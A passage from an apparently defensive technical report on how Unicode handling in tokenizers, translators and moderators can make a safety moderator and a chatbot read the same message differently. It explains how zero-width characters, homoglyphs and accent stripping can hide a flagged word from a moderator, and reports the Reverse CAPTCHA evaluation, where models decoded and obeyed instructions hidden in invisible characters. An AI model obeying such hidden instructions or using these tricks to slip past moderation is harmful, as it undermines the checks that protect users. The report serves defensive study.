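The result changes if the translator's developer chose the identity rule without byte fallback and the vocabulary has none of the unusual characters. The ligature and the accent each become an unknown token, and the three full-width letters together become another. The translator then receives the equivalent of "I want thin biscuits [unknown] peanuts", with the word for "without" missing. The moderator would probably still flag the message because it mentions peanuts, but a staff member reading the English might think the customer wants them. The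 target model still has every byte of the original.

### Ill-formed UTF-8

Not every sequence of bytes is valid UTF-8. The letter *í* takes two bytes, C3 and AD. If a program limits a field to four bytes and cuts *maní* off after C3, the text is ill-formed, because C3 alone does not encode any character.

Software that encounters a stray byte can reject the text, drop the byte or replace it with U+FFFD, the replacement character, which most fonts draw as a question mark in a diamond. The Unicode Standard strongly discourages silent dropping because the text on either side can join up and take on a new meaning. This can still happen if a later stage drops the replacement character. In llama.cpp, the code for BERT-style models skips U+FFFD, so a word with one in the middle closes up. If a pipeline checks that a message is valid UTF-8 before passing it on, every component at least starts from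 the same characters.

Language models can also produce ill-formed text, because a byte-level token may end partway through a character. Firestone and colleagues give an example from the *Rigveda*, a Sanskrit text. One of OpenAI's tokenizers splits the text's first nine code points into 12 tokens, and the first token contains only two of a letter's three bytes. A program that decodes each token separately will therefore damage the text, and several widely used programs for serving language models had this bug. A safety check that translates or classifies replies as they stream out must wait for complete characters before decoding them.

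### When the program differs from the tokenizer file

A tokenizer file describes the stages that turn text into tokens, but the program that runs the model has to carry them out. Hugging Face's library reads the normalizer from the file. Other programs contain their own versions of the stages, and these do not always match the file.

llama.cpp stores each model in a format called GGUF. According to ggml's *gguf.md*, the format's specification, the model file should contain all the information that a program needs to load the model. For pre-splitting, this information is a label. Contributors run a script, llama.cpp's *convert_hf_to_gguf_update.py*, which helps them identify a model's pre-splitting method so that the header of the GGUF file can name it. llama.cpp then uses its own implementation of that method.

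How llama.cpp normalizes text depends on the tokenizer design. For Unigram models, it applies the replacement table from the model file to reproduce SentencePiece's rule. For BERT-style models, the May 2026 code always applies a version of NFD and lowercasing. A later change, *vocab : refactor normalizer flags into options struct, add strip_accents*, puts the normalizer settings in one place and adds an option for stripping accents.

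For BPE models, the tokenizing function passes text straight to the pre-split stage without Unicode normalization, even if the model's tokenizer file specifies NFC. The five-code-point spelling of *maní* therefore stays as it is unless the calling program has already normalized the message. A program that follows the file would give the same model the four-code-point spelling. Most users would never notice, because text from ordinary keyboards is usually in NFC already.

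The pre-split patterns can differ too. llama.cpp's developers rewrote some of them and kept the originals as comments. For the tokenizer type labelled GPT-4o, the original pattern allows combining marks inside a word, but the rewritten one allows only letters, so llama.cpp as written would split the accent from *maní*. In a comment above the BPE code, the developers warn that its simplified handling of Unicode "most likely does not work 100% correctly".

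Other programs handle normalization differently. Opensecura's copy of the documentation for IREE, another system for running models, lists NFC and lowercasing among the tokenizer's normalization steps. A Rust library on docs.rs defines NFC, NFKC and other normalizers to match those in Hugging Face's files. OpenVINO comes with a ready-made normalization table, which may be out of date after a SentencePiece update until its developers regenerate it.

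The word "normalizer" can mislead. pkg.go.dev's *tokenizer* (2026), the documentation of a tokenizer written in Go, describes an option named after the SentencePiece normalizer. According to its description, the option only replaces spaces with the mark ▁ instead of using GPT-2's byte encoding, so a developer who expected it to apply NFKC would be wrong.

Some differences arise when a program loads the vocabulary. In GitHub's *LLMEval crashing due to force unwrapping of optional in token decode*, users traced a crash to two entries in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma model. Both looked like "#", but one also contained an invisible character. The program, written in Swift, apparently treated them as the same string and kept only one. It crashed when the model produced the other token, because it could not turn that token back into text. If a program confuses two tokens while reading a message,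 it can instead give the network the wrong number without showing an error.

Developers can catch such faults by comparing a program's tokens with those from the original tokenizer. When llama.cpp's contributors added code for Qwen3.5's pattern, in a change titled *unicode,test*, they also added a test vocabulary, a set of test texts and the expected output. Such a test finds a difference only if its texts include the characters that cause it, and every program described here would handle plain English in much the same way.

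## What happens to invisible and direction-control characters?

An invisible character is a valid code point that is normally not displayed. Software stores and sends it like any letter, so a message can contain several without the sender or a human reviewer noticing. Most invisible characters have an ordinary purpose, such as controlling where a line may break or how letters connect. None of the four normalization forms removes them, so what reaches the network depends on the other stages of each front end.

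The Unicode Standard's *Special Areas and Format Characters* describes the main kinds, which the table groups by purpose.

| Characters | Purpose | What a screen shows | What a front end may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | Marks a possible word or line break | Nothing | Delete it, turn it into a space, or keep it |
| Joiner and non-joiner | Connect or separate neighbouring characters | A change in the neighbours' shape, or nothing | Delete them, turn them into spaces, or keep them |
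| Variation selectors | Choose a version of the preceding character | A change in that character, or nothing | Delete them, sometimes together with accents, or keep them |
| Tag characters | Specify a region in some flag emoji | A different flag, or nothing | Delete them, replace them with unknown tokens, or keep four bytes for each |
| Directional controls | Set the order in which mixed text appears | Neighbouring text in a different place, or nothing | Delete them, turn them into spaces, or keep them |
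| Deletion controls, such as backspace | Moved the cursor back or erased a character on older devices | Depends on the program | Delete the control but leave the character it was meant to erase |

No single Unicode category covers all invisible and direction-control characters. The joiners, tags and directional controls are format characters, the variation selectors are combining marks, like accents, and backspace is a control code. The format category also includes a few visible signs, such as the Arabic year sign, U+0601. Two front ends that "remove control characters" may therefore remove different characters.

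### Zero-width spaces and joiners

The word joiner, U+2060, prevents a line break between its neighbours, whereas the zero-width space allows one. An older character, U+FEFF, also prevents a line break, except at the start of a file, where it can indicate the byte order. A program that appends one file to another without removing the second file's U+FEFF can leave it in the middle of the text. A chatbot that pastes a menu file into its prompt may add an invisible U+FEFF in the same way.

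The joiner, U+200D, and the non-joiner, U+200C, affect only the shapes of the characters around them. According to the Unicode Standard, they don't mark word boundaries.

Persian uses the non-joiner in everyday spelling. Most Persian letters connect to their neighbours and change shape when they do. The non-joiner keeps two parts of a word apart without leaving a full space. "I want" is *mi-khāham*, with the non-joiner where this Latin spelling has a hyphen. *Connecting the Persian-speaking World through Transliteration* (Merchant, Kakolu Ramarao and Tang, 2025) lists plural endings and compound nouns among its other uses, and notes that people writing informally often leave it out or type a space instead. The word for "I want" therefore has three common spellings. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) points out that a tokenizer may treat such variants differently unless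 its developer sets explicit rules.

In Indic scripts, a consonant normally carries a built-in vowel. A sign called a virama removes that vowel, and the consonant often merges with the next one into a combined shape. A joiner after the virama requests a half-form of the first consonant, while a non-joiner keeps the virama visible. In Hindi this usually affects only the appearance. Sinhala depends on the joiner more. The usual spelling of *Sri* in *Sri Lanka* contains one, and without it the two consonants appear separately. The Unicode Standard advises search programs to ignore both characters in most text, but warns that removing them blindly from Indic scripts can lose distinctions that matter to readers.

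The joiner also combines existing emoji into new ones. A woman (U+1F469), a joiner and a frying pan with an egg (U+1F373) produce a woman cook. If the bakery's customer sends this emoji and a front end deletes the joiner, the network receives separate emoji for a woman and a frying pan. A model then has to infer that the customer meant a cook, which it could probably do.

### Variation selectors and tag characters

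A variation selector follows another character and specifies which version of it to display. For example, the heart ❤ (U+2764) can appear as a plain text symbol or as a red emoji, and adding U+FE0F after it selects the emoji. A selector has a visible effect only when the combination is on one of three official lists.

Selectors also preserve distinctions that normalization would erase. Unicode keeps 1,002 Chinese characters for compatibility with older standards, and all four normalization forms replace them with their standard equivalents. A family that prefers the older shape of a character in its name can use the standard character followed by a selector, a sequence that normalization leaves unchanged. But selectors are combining marks, so a front end that strips accents may delete them too.

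The Consortium added tag characters to mark the language of plain text, then deprecated them when this proved complicated and unnecessary. It later restored all but one for use in emoji. The flag of England, for instance, is a black flag followed by invisible tags that identify the region. If a front end deletes the tags, only the black flag remains.

### Stored order and displayed order

Computers store Arabic in reading order, and display software puts the first letter on the right. In text that mixes Arabic and English, Unicode's Bidirectional Algorithm arranges the Arabic letters from right to left and the English ones from left to right. Most punctuation takes its direction from the surrounding text.

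Mixing left-to-right and right-to-left text can put a symbol in the wrong place on the screen. Suppose a customer writes to a bakery in Arabic and asks for a cake named Choco+. The plus sign is between an English name and Arabic text, so it takes the direction of the Arabic sentence, and the screen shows +Choco. Adding a left-to-right mark (U+200E) after the plus sign fixes this, because the mark is invisible but affects the layout as an English letter would. The letters and the plus sign are stored in the same order with or without the mark.

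Other directional controls come in pairs and apply to everything between them. An isolate prevents a name or phone number from disturbing the order of the text around it. An override forces all the characters inside it to run in one direction. For example, the Spanish word *pan* ("bread") inside a right-to-left override appears on screen as *nap*.

The translator and the target model still receive the letters in stored order, *p*, *a*, *n*, because tokenizers don't apply the display algorithm. If both front ends delete the controls, the two networks receive the same word, and only a human reading the original message sees something else. The networks can receive different input if one front end handles the controls differently, for example by replacing each with an unknown token.

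Paired controls are also easy to break. The Unicode Standard requires programs that edit text to keep the pairs intact, but notes that many either don't try or get it wrong. A router like X-Guard's, which divides mixed messages into blocks by language, might put the opening control in one block and the closing control in another. An unclosed control stops working at the end of the paragraph, but a reviewer could still see part of the reassembled message in the wrong order.

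### Backspace and other old controls

Unicode inherited 65 control codes from older standards, including backspace (U+0008) and delete (U+007F). The Unicode Standard specifies what ten of them mean, mainly tabs, line breaks and separators, and leaves the rest, including backspace, to the application. Programs can therefore display backspace differently. *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, a website by Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues about such characters, notes that deletion controls hide text only in some settings, such as the output of Python's print function.

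Old software used backspace to print one character over another. Some Unix manual tools still make a letter bold by storing it twice with a backspace in between, which a manual viewer shows as a single bold letter. If someone pastes the raw text into a chat and the front end removes only the backspaces, every bold letter appears twice, and *maní* becomes *mmaanníí*. The translator and the target model may then receive the same text, but it differs from what the manual's reader saw.

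The Unicode Standard similarly warns about annotation characters, which attach a note to a piece of text. A program that deletes these characters but leaves the note in the sentence can make the sentence unreadable or even reverse its meaning.

### One invisible character, several readings

Suppose a customer copies *maní* from a web page that placed a zero-width space after *ma* to let narrow screens break the line there. The word looks normal on the customer's screen. The table shows what a network may receive.

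| Treatment by the front end | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete the character | *maní* |
| Turn it into an ordinary space | *ma ní* |
| Replace it with an unknown token | *ma*, unknown token, *ní* |
| Keep it | *ma*, the bytes E2 80 8B or a token for them, *ní* |

If the translator's front end inserts a space at the invisible character, it splits *maní* into two fragments that aren't Spanish words. The network may copy the fragments into the English text or leave them out, and either way the moderator has no mention of peanuts to flag. But if the target model's front end deletes the character, the chatbot receives *maní* intact.

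A target model that keeps the invisible character doesn't receive the usual token for *maní*, but it still receives all the letters in order and may recognize the word. A pre-split pattern that groups only letters makes the word harder to recognize, because it splits the word at that character.

If the moderator deletes the invisible characters and the chatbot keeps them, the moderator correctly flags the message, even though the chatbot might have struggled to read it. But deleting them can also join two words that only a zero-width space separated.

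The best treatment therefore depends on the character. Replacing a zero-width space with an ordinary space preserves the word boundary it marks, but replacing a non-joiner with a space splits a word that the writer meant to keep whole. In Persian this may do little harm, since the result matches a common informal spelling that a translator has probably seen in training. The later section on defences covers removal rules and their drawbacks.

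Most language models seem to keep invisible characters. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025) compared the tokenizers of 14 existing models. Eleven represent zero-width characters with tokens, and ByT5, which works directly on bytes, keeps all three bytes of each. Only XGLM and mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, normalize or remove them. The translators NLLB-200, mBART-50 and MADLAD-400 use SentencePiece, as XGLM does, and may also normalize or remove these characters if their model files contain a similar normalization rule.

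*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) measures how many tokens invisible characters add when inserted after a letter. Of the tokenizers tested, only the one for t5-small, a small Google model, ignored any of the characters, and it ignored just six. The tokenizer for flan-t5-small, a further-trained version of the same model, ignored none. About 22% of the invisible characters added exactly one token, compared with 21% of emoji. Researchers found in 2021 that some classifiers ignored invisible characters altogether, as a later section describes.

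Even when an invisible character is kept, a model may misread the word around it. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 small language models that differed only in their tokenizers, then gave them easy multiple-choice questions with and without added zero-width characters. In Persian, the added characters lowered accuracy by an average of 24% relative to the original questions. In Chinese, accuracy barely changed, rising by 1%. The researchers suggest that Persian is more sensitive because a misplaced character can disturb both the spacing between words and the connections between letters.

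In Persian, the drop in accuracy ranged from 9% with mBERT's tokenizer to 38% with Qwen-3's. mBERT's and XGLM's tokenizers both remove the characters, but accuracy fell by 19% with XGLM's, slightly more than with two tokenizers that keep them, so it is unclear whether removing them helps. The test started from only 40 questions per language, so small differences mean little. The models had about a billion parameters each, and none was a translator.

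### The Reverse CAPTCHA evaluation

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) used 30 trivia questions to test models on the more demanding task of recovering a whole instruction from invisible characters. Each question had a visible correct answer, while invisible characters in the same text encoded an instruction to give a different, harmless answer. Graves counted a response as compliant only if it contained the hidden answer and not the visible one.

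The evaluation covered five models from two providers: GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic. Each model answered with and without a tool for running Python code. Graves used two invisible encodings and four conditions:

- The prompt gave no hint of hidden content.
- The system prompt, the developer's instructions to the model, identified the invisible characters but not how to decode them.
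- The system prompt also gave full decoding rules.
- The system prompt gave the full rules, and the hidden instruction used more forceful wording.

Each run had 270 cases, including those from a control version with no hidden text. Repeated runs produced 8,308 graded responses. The table gives the share of responses that complied, averaged over both encodings and all four conditions.

| Model | Without the code tool | With the code tool |
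|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool made such a difference because decoding requires exact work on a long series of characters. Without tools, a language model has to recognize the pattern from its tokens, and one mistake can spoil the result. With Python, it can write a short program to convert the characters exactly. Graves found that compliant responses with the tool typically included such a program. This works only if the tokenizer has preserved the hidden characters.

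Without hints, models rarely complied even when they had the tool. Compliance was at most 1.1% with the tool off and 0% to 11% with it on. The most susceptible combinations of model and encoding reached 98% to 100%, but only with both the tool and hints. Graves therefore uses the results with hints to measure what models can decode when told how, and the results without hints to measure how often they do it unprompted. The hints appeared in the system prompt, which chatbot users normally can't edit.

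Compliance also depended on the encoding. With the tool and hints, GPT-5.2 complied in about 70% of cases for one encoding and almost none for the other. Claude Opus 4 reached 48% to 68% for the first encoding and 100% for the second. Graves suggests that differences in tokenizers or training data may explain this, but did not inspect the tokenizers.

The effect of forceful wording is less clear. Compliance was lower with forceful wording for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2, and higher for Claude Sonnet 4. However, the rates for the milder wording appear to include the cases without hints, where compliance was very low, so Claude Sonnet 4's higher rate may come from the decoding rules rather than the wording.

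Graves tested only whether the target model could recover hidden content, without a translator or a moderator. If a translator removed the invisible characters, the moderator would judge only the trivia question, and whether the hidden instruction worked would depend largely on the target model's tools and hints. The low rates without tools do not mean that models ignore invisible characters in general, because decoding an entire instruction is much harder than reading *maní* with one zero-width space in the middle, where every letter is still present.

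## What happens when a letter is replaced by one that looks the same?

Homoglyphs are characters that look the same, or nearly the same, but have different code points, such as the Latin *a* (U+0061) and the Cyrillic *а* (U+0430). A person who reads *maní* spelled with the Cyrillic letter notices nothing unusual, but a tokenizer's vocabulary almost certainly lacks that spelling.

People can type homoglyphs by accident. The Cyrillic *с* on a standard Russian keyboard is on the same key as the Latin *c* on an English one, so someone who writes in both languages may type the wrong letter when the keyboard is set to the other layout.

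### Why alphabets share letter shapes

The Latin and Cyrillic alphabets both developed from the Greek one, and in the early eighteenth century Peter the Great had Russian type redrawn to look more like Latin type. Letters with the same shape often have different sounds. For example, a capital *H* stands for *h* in English, *n* in Russian and *ee* in modern Greek.

Unicode gives letters that look the same separate code points because software needs to distinguish them. The small form of *B* is *b* in the Latin alphabet, *в* in Cyrillic and *β* in Greek, so a program that stored all three capitals as one character could not determine which small letter to use. Older character sets for Russian and Greek also listed their letters separately from the Latin ones, and text had to convert to Unicode and back without changing.

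### Homoglyphs and compatibility variants

NFKC replaces compatibility variants, such as full-width letters, but not homoglyphs from another alphabet, however close the resemblance.

| Character | Looks like | Relation in Unicode | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ａ (U+FF21) | A | Wide form of *A* | A |
| 𝐇 (U+1D407) | H | Mathematical bold form of *H* | H |
| ǉ (U+01C9) | lj | One character for two letters | lj |
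| Cyrillic а (U+0430) | a | None | unchanged |
| Greek ο (U+03BF) | o | None | unchanged |
| Cherokee Ꭺ (U+13AA) | A | None | unchanged |

Whether a front end applies NFKC therefore matters for bold mathematical letters but not for a Cyrillic *а*.

### How one letter affects each component

Suppose the bakery's customer asks "¿La torta lleva maní?" and the last word contains a Cyrillic *а*.

A translator trained on both Russian and Spanish should have the Cyrillic *а* in its vocabulary, but it is unlikely to have *mаní* spelled with that letter. Its tokenizer may therefore split the word into *m*, *а* and *ní*, a sequence that was rare or absent in training. A translator built only for Spanish and English may have no Cyrillic letters in its vocabulary. In that case, its tokenizer inserts an unknown token unless it has byte fallback.

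In either case the network may leave the word out, guess another one or copy it into the English. Copying helps less here than with a correctly spelled word, because the translation "Does the cake have maní?" still contains the Cyrillic letter. A moderator that can recognize the Spanish word must also recognize its altered spelling.

The router can also misidentify the language. Libraries such as langdetect, which X-Guard uses, identify a language from short sequences of letters. One Cyrillic letter in a long Spanish sentence probably won't change the result, but a short message gives the library less evidence. If the customer asks only "¿Cacao?" and all five letters are Cyrillic, the router will probably choose a language such as Russian. The translator then receives a non-existent Russian word, pronounced roughly "sasao".

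A byte-level target model receives the bytes D0 B0 for the Cyrillic letter instead of 61 for the Latin "a". The other letters of *maní* are unchanged and the rest of the question is about a cake's ingredients, so a capable model may work out that the customer means peanuts. If the model works this out but the translator doesn't, the moderator can miss the message. A later section reports how much homoglyphs reduce the accuracy of translators and language models in tests.

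In 2021, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues reported that replacing one letter of "paypal" with a Cyrillic look-alike changed Google Translate's English-to-Russian output to the word for "father". Because the output was an ordinary Russian word, a moderator that read only the translation would have had no reason to suspect an error. The example describes the service as it was five years ago, and it does not show which stage caused the error.

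### The skeleton algorithm

*Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Davis and Suignard, 2025), which is Unicode Technical Standard 39, defines a separate procedure for finding look-alikes. The procedure uses a table, confusables.txt, that gives characters a prototype, meaning one or more characters that stand for their shape. The prototype of the Cyrillic *а* is the Latin *a*, and the prototype of *œ* is *o* followed by *e*. A character without an entry is its own prototype.

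For text that runs from left to right, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Convert the text to NFD, which separates accents from their letters.
2. Delete default-ignorable characters, such as the zero-width space.
3. Replace every remaining character with its prototype.
4. Apply NFD again, because the replacements may not be in normalized form.

The result is the text's skeleton. Two texts are confusable if their skeletons match:

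X ≅ Y if and only if skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y)

The table compares the word *café* in ordinary characters with a version that looks the same but has a Cyrillic *с* and *а*, a zero-width space after the *f*, and an accent stored as a separate character.

| Stage | Ordinary *café* | Look-alike *café* |
|---|---|---|
| Original | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+00E9 | U+0441 U+0430 U+0066 U+200B U+0065 U+0301 |
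| 1. NFD | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+0065 U+0301 | unchanged |
| 2. Delete invisible characters | unchanged | U+0441 U+0430 U+0066 U+0065 U+0301 |
| 3. Replace with prototypes | unchanged | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+0065 U+0301 |
| 4. NFD | unchanged | unchanged |

The last code points in both columns are the same, so the words are confusable. NFKC alone would not make them match, because it keeps the invisible character and both Cyrillic letters.

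Two texts with Hebrew or Arabic letters can look alike on the screen even though their characters are stored in a different order. For such text, the full algorithm first arranges the characters as a screen would display them and replaces mirrored symbols, such as brackets, with the ones a reader would see. Whether two texts look alike also depends on the direction of the surrounding paragraph. Davis and Suignard give two short strings of letters, digits and Hebrew that look the same in a left-to-right paragraph but different in a right-to-left one.

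### Mixed-script and whole-script checks

The standard also has checks that look at which scripts a word uses. Each character has a set of scripts in which it can occur, and the program takes the scripts that all the characters have in common:

scripts(word) = S(c₁) ∩ S(c₂) ∩ … ∩ S(cₙ)

A word is mixed-script if its characters have no script in common. The look-alike *café* is mixed-script because its *с* is Cyrillic and its *f* is Latin. Most digits and punctuation marks count as belonging to every script, so they don't affect the result. Japanese normally combines several scripts, and the standard treats that combination as a single script so that ordinary Japanese words don't count as mixed-script.

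Mathematical letters count as belonging to every script, so a word that combines an ordinary *C* with mathematical letters passes a script check, although NFKC would change it. A program needs both NFKC and a script check to cover compatibility variants and mixed alphabets.

The check cannot detect a word written entirely in look-alikes from one other alphabet. The Russian word *оса* ("wasp") and the Spanish word *oca* ("goose") have the same skeleton, but each uses only one script. In the standard, such a pair is called whole-script confusables. To find them, a program looks for a single-script string that has the same skeleton as the original but shares no script with it.

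This check flags a lot of normal text because many Latin and Cyrillic letters look the same. The Unicode Consortium suggests considering where the word appears. The Latin word *circle* is normal in an address that ends in .com, and its Cyrillic look-alike may be legitimate under the Russian ending .рф, but a browser might warn the user if each appeared under the other ending. In a chat, the surrounding words can help in a similar way. The Cyrillic *оса* is probably the word for "wasp" in a Russian sentence and a suspicious spelling in a Spanish one.

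Checking a whole message for mixed scripts would flag one from a customer who asks in Russian whether the bakery accepts "PayPal". Checking each word separately avoids this, but would still flag names that deliberately mix alphabets, such as "Toys-Я-Us". Unicode defines several levels of strictness for identifiers such as usernames. One level allows Latin to be mixed with one other widely used script, except Cyrillic or Greek.

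Whether a word counts as mixed-script can also depend on the Unicode version. In version 17.0, the Chinese word for karaoke, *卡拉OK*, is mixed-script because it combines Chinese characters with Latin letters. Version 18.0 recognizes a writing system that combines the two, so the word no longer counts as mixed-script.

### Why a skeleton cannot replace the text

Sending the skeleton to both the translator and the target model would give them the same characters but could change the meaning, because the algorithm keeps only the information needed to compare shapes. The table maps the digit 1 to a small *l* and 0 to a capital *O*, so an oven temperature of 180 becomes "l8O". The Bengali digit *৪* means four but looks like an 8, so replacing it with its look-alike would change a customer's order from four items to eight. A Russian question about *оса* (wasp) would reach the translator as one about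 *oca*, which it could read as the Italian word for goose.

The table also merges some characters that readers can easily distinguish. If X looks like Y and Y looks like Z, the algorithm treats X and Z as confusable too. Turkish *ı* and *i* share a skeleton because they look the same when an accent replaces the dot on the *i*. *Kır* ("countryside") and *kir* ("dirt") therefore match, although neither has an accent. The Unicode Consortium accepts such matches because measuring how close each pair looks would need more computation and better data.

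For these reasons, the Consortium tells developers to use skeletons only inside a program and never to display them or use them as normalized identifiers. It describes the output as "a hodgepodge of different scripts". Skeletons can also change between Unicode versions, so a program that stores them has to recalculate them after an update.

A website that registers usernames can compare the skeleton of a new name with those of existing names. Chat messages have no ready-made list to be compared with. The bakery could check each word against a short list that includes *maní*, but a general moderator has no complete list of words to look for. The later section on defences covers other ways to map homoglyphs and their drawbacks.

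### The conflict with NFKC

The confusables table and NFKC sometimes give the same character different replacements. The developer paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, counted the conflicts in Unicode 16.0:

- The long s, *ſ* (U+017F), becomes *f* in the table and *s* under NFKC.
- Sixteen variants of capital *I* become a small *l* in the table and an ordinary *I* under NFKC.
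- Seven variants of the digit 0 become a capital *O* in the table and an ordinary 0 under NFKC.
- Seven variants of the digit 1 become a small *l* in the table and an ordinary 1 under NFKC.

Printers used the long s until around 1800. If a customer pastes "ſour milk" from an old recipe, NFKC produces "sour milk", which is what the writer meant. The skeleton algorithm begins with NFD, which doesn't change the long s, but the table then changes it to *f*, so the skeleton of *ſour* is *four*. Both results make sense for their purpose, since the long s means *s* but looks like *f*.

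The order of the steps therefore matters for the long s. A program that applies NFKC before the skeleton algorithm will match *ſour* with *sour*, and one that doesn't will match it with *four*. The other 30 conflicts disappear once the program has applied both steps. For example, NFKC turns a bold zero into an ordinary 0, and the table then maps that 0 to *O*, which is also the bold zero's prototype. If a program also converts the text to lower case after NFKC, the variants of capital *I* become *i* instead of *l*, and those 16 conflicts remain.

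paultendo concludes that after NFKC the 31 entries are unused code rather than a security hole. In a later post, paultendo, in *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, called his original focus on systems that apply NFKC first "narrow", because he had found that very few do. According to the post, the Chromium browser uses NFD, the Rust programming language uses NFC, and the web framework Django does not normalize at all. In such systems, the table's entries for the 31 characters still serve their purpose.

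The count may differ for Unicode 18.0, which the Consortium published in September 2026. Constable (2026), in *Unicode 18.0 Beta Review Opens for Feedback*, announced "significant revisions" to the table. According to the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*, these include removing entries for characters that never occur in NFD text. Those removals would not affect the 31 characters, because NFD leaves them all unchanged, but the Consortium also corrected and added other entries.

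### Why coverage differs between scripts and fonts

Contributors built the table partly by running programs over many fonts to find characters with identical glyphs. Volunteers, including native speakers of languages with different writing systems, supplied more candidates. The editors then removed pairs that always looked distinct at common sizes. They concentrated on characters allowed in identifiers and on the fonts that major operating systems use in menus and address bars, so the table is probably less complete for rare scripts and decorative fonts.

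The Unicode Consortium notes that the complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia need special attention. Its table of look-alike characters can map a single character to another character or to a sequence, but it cannot match two sequences that look alike only as a whole. In Tamil, for instance, the word *shri* can start with either of two letters. The letters normally look different, but on some common platforms the two spellings of the word look identical.

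Reviewers have also found gaps in better-known scripts. Scherer, Freytag and colleagues (2021) passed on a user's report that the German *ß* was missing as a look-alike of *B*. *Response to PRI 451* compared the table with rules that panels of local experts and users had drawn up for internet domain names in most widely used scripts. It found characters that the panels considered too similar to coexist but the table did not list.

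Automated comparison produces a longer list of possible gaps. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo ranked characters by the similarity of their images. Of the 793 candidates, 377 resembled *l*, *i* or *j*, which consist mostly of a vertical stroke. Some comparisons used different fonts for the two characters, and a high similarity score does not prove that a reader would confuse the characters in a word.

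The font also determines whether a human reviewer can notice a substitution. The Cyrillic и looks different from a Latin u in upright type, but the two usually look identical in italics. The font doesn't change the code points that the translator and the target model receive, so a substituted letter that a reader would spot immediately can disrupt their tokens as much as a perfect look-alike.

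## What is lost when accents and vowel marks are stripped?

Some systems delete the marks on letters before splitting text into tokens, so *maní* becomes *mani*. People often leave marks out when they type, and stripping them gives the model the same input for either spelling. It also keeps the vocabulary smaller. But many languages use marks to distinguish words, and stripping them can make different words identical.

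The usual method has two steps. The program converts the text to NFD or NFKD, which separates most marks from their letters, and then deletes the marks. The result depends on which characters the program counts as marks. Unicode's Mark category has three parts:

- Nonspacing marks (Mn) take up no width of their own. The acute accent is one.
- Spacing marks (Mc) do take up width. They include many Indic vowel signs.
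- Enclosing marks (Me) surround another character, like the box around the digit in a keycap emoji.

### Two normalizers with different rules

Hugging Face's library has two tools that strip accents, and they delete different characters, according to the source code in docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2*. BertNormalizer converts the text to NFD and removes only nonspacing marks, while StripAccents removes every combining mark. In a closely related library, "combining mark" means any character in Unicode's Mark category, according to Apache Teaclave's *Function unicode_normalization::char::is_combining_mark*.

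| | BertNormalizer | StripAccents |
|---|---|---|
| Separates marks from letters first | Yes, with NFD | No |
| Nonspacing marks | Deletes them | Deletes them |
| Spacing and enclosing marks | Keeps them | Deletes them |
| When it strips | By default, unless the developer turns off lowercasing or accent stripping | Whenever the developer includes it |

BertNormalizer lowercases text by default and leaves its accent setting empty. When the accent setting is empty, the code uses the lowercase setting to decide whether to strip accents, so a developer who only wanted lowercase text also loses the accents. Hugging Face explains that this follows the original BERT.

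StripAccents may do nothing when an accented letter is stored as a single code point. A GitHub user ran it on "Héllò hôw are ü?", which was stored this way, and got the same text back. Applying NFKD first solved the problem. Without that step, StripAccents turns the five-code-point spelling of *maní* into *mani* but leaves the four-code-point spelling unchanged, so two spellings that Unicode treats as equivalent become different words.

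BertNormalizer also doesn't recombine the characters it decomposes to strip accents, so even the Korean syllable 한, which has no accent, reaches the tokenizer as three code points instead of one.

### How the loss differs between languages

Removing a single accent can change what a sentence means. One of the library's tests checks that StripAccents turns the Spanish *Me llamó* ("She called me") into *Me llamo* ("My name is").

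Stripping accents makes many pairs of French words identical. *Pâte* ("dough") and *pâté* both become *pate*, and *pêche* ("peach") and *péché* ("sin") both become *peche*. *Gâteau salé* ("savoury cake") becomes *gateau sale*, which reads as "dirty cake". The surrounding words often settle the meaning, but not always. *Il mange* ("he eats") and *il a mangé* ("he has eaten") remain distinct without the accent because the second has an extra word, but *ou* ("or") and *où* ("where") differ only by the accent.

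Vietnamese depends on its marks much more, because they show both a syllable's tone and the quality of its vowel. *A Survey on Vietnamese Document Analysis and Recognition* (2025) gives the example of *ma* ("ghost"), *má* ("mother") and *mà* ("but"), which all become *ma* when the marks are stripped.

These tools also delete marks that are parts of letters readers wouldn't call accented. NFD separates the Russian *й* into *и* and a breve, and the Japanese *ぎ* (*gi*) into *き* (*ki*) and a voicing mark. In the table, both tools start from correctly spelled words, and StripAccents runs after NFKD.

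| Original | After BertNormalizer | After NFKD and StripAccents |
|---|---|---|
| Russian чай ("tea") | чаи ("teas") | чаи ("teas") |
| Japanese かぎ ("key") | かき ("persimmon") | かき ("persimmon") |
| Arabic سأل ("he asked") | سال ("it flowed") | سال ("it flowed") |
| Hindi केला ("banana") | कला ("art") | कल ("yesterday" or "tomorrow") |
| Thai น้ำ ("water") | นำ ("to lead") | นา ("rice field") |

The Hindi row shows the difference between nonspacing and spacing marks. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, the signs for *u*, *ū*, *e* and *ai* are nonspacing, while those for *ā*, *i*, *ī*, *o* and *au* are spacing. BertNormalizer therefore deletes the *e* of *kelā* and keeps the long *ā*, while StripAccents deletes both.

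The virama, which removes a consonant's built-in vowel, is also nonspacing. Without it, हिन्दी (*hindī*) becomes हिनदी, which spells *hinadī*. StripAccents leaves only the consonants, हनद. A Hindi speaker wouldn't use either spelling, even in a hurried message.

In the Thai row, the two tools differ because they use different normalization forms. The last character of *น้ำ* has only a compatibility decomposition, which BertNormalizer doesn't apply, so it deletes only the tone mark. The other combination does apply it and also deletes part of the vowel. The library's developers included this sequence in a test of StripAccents, so they expected this result.

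### Arabic and Hebrew

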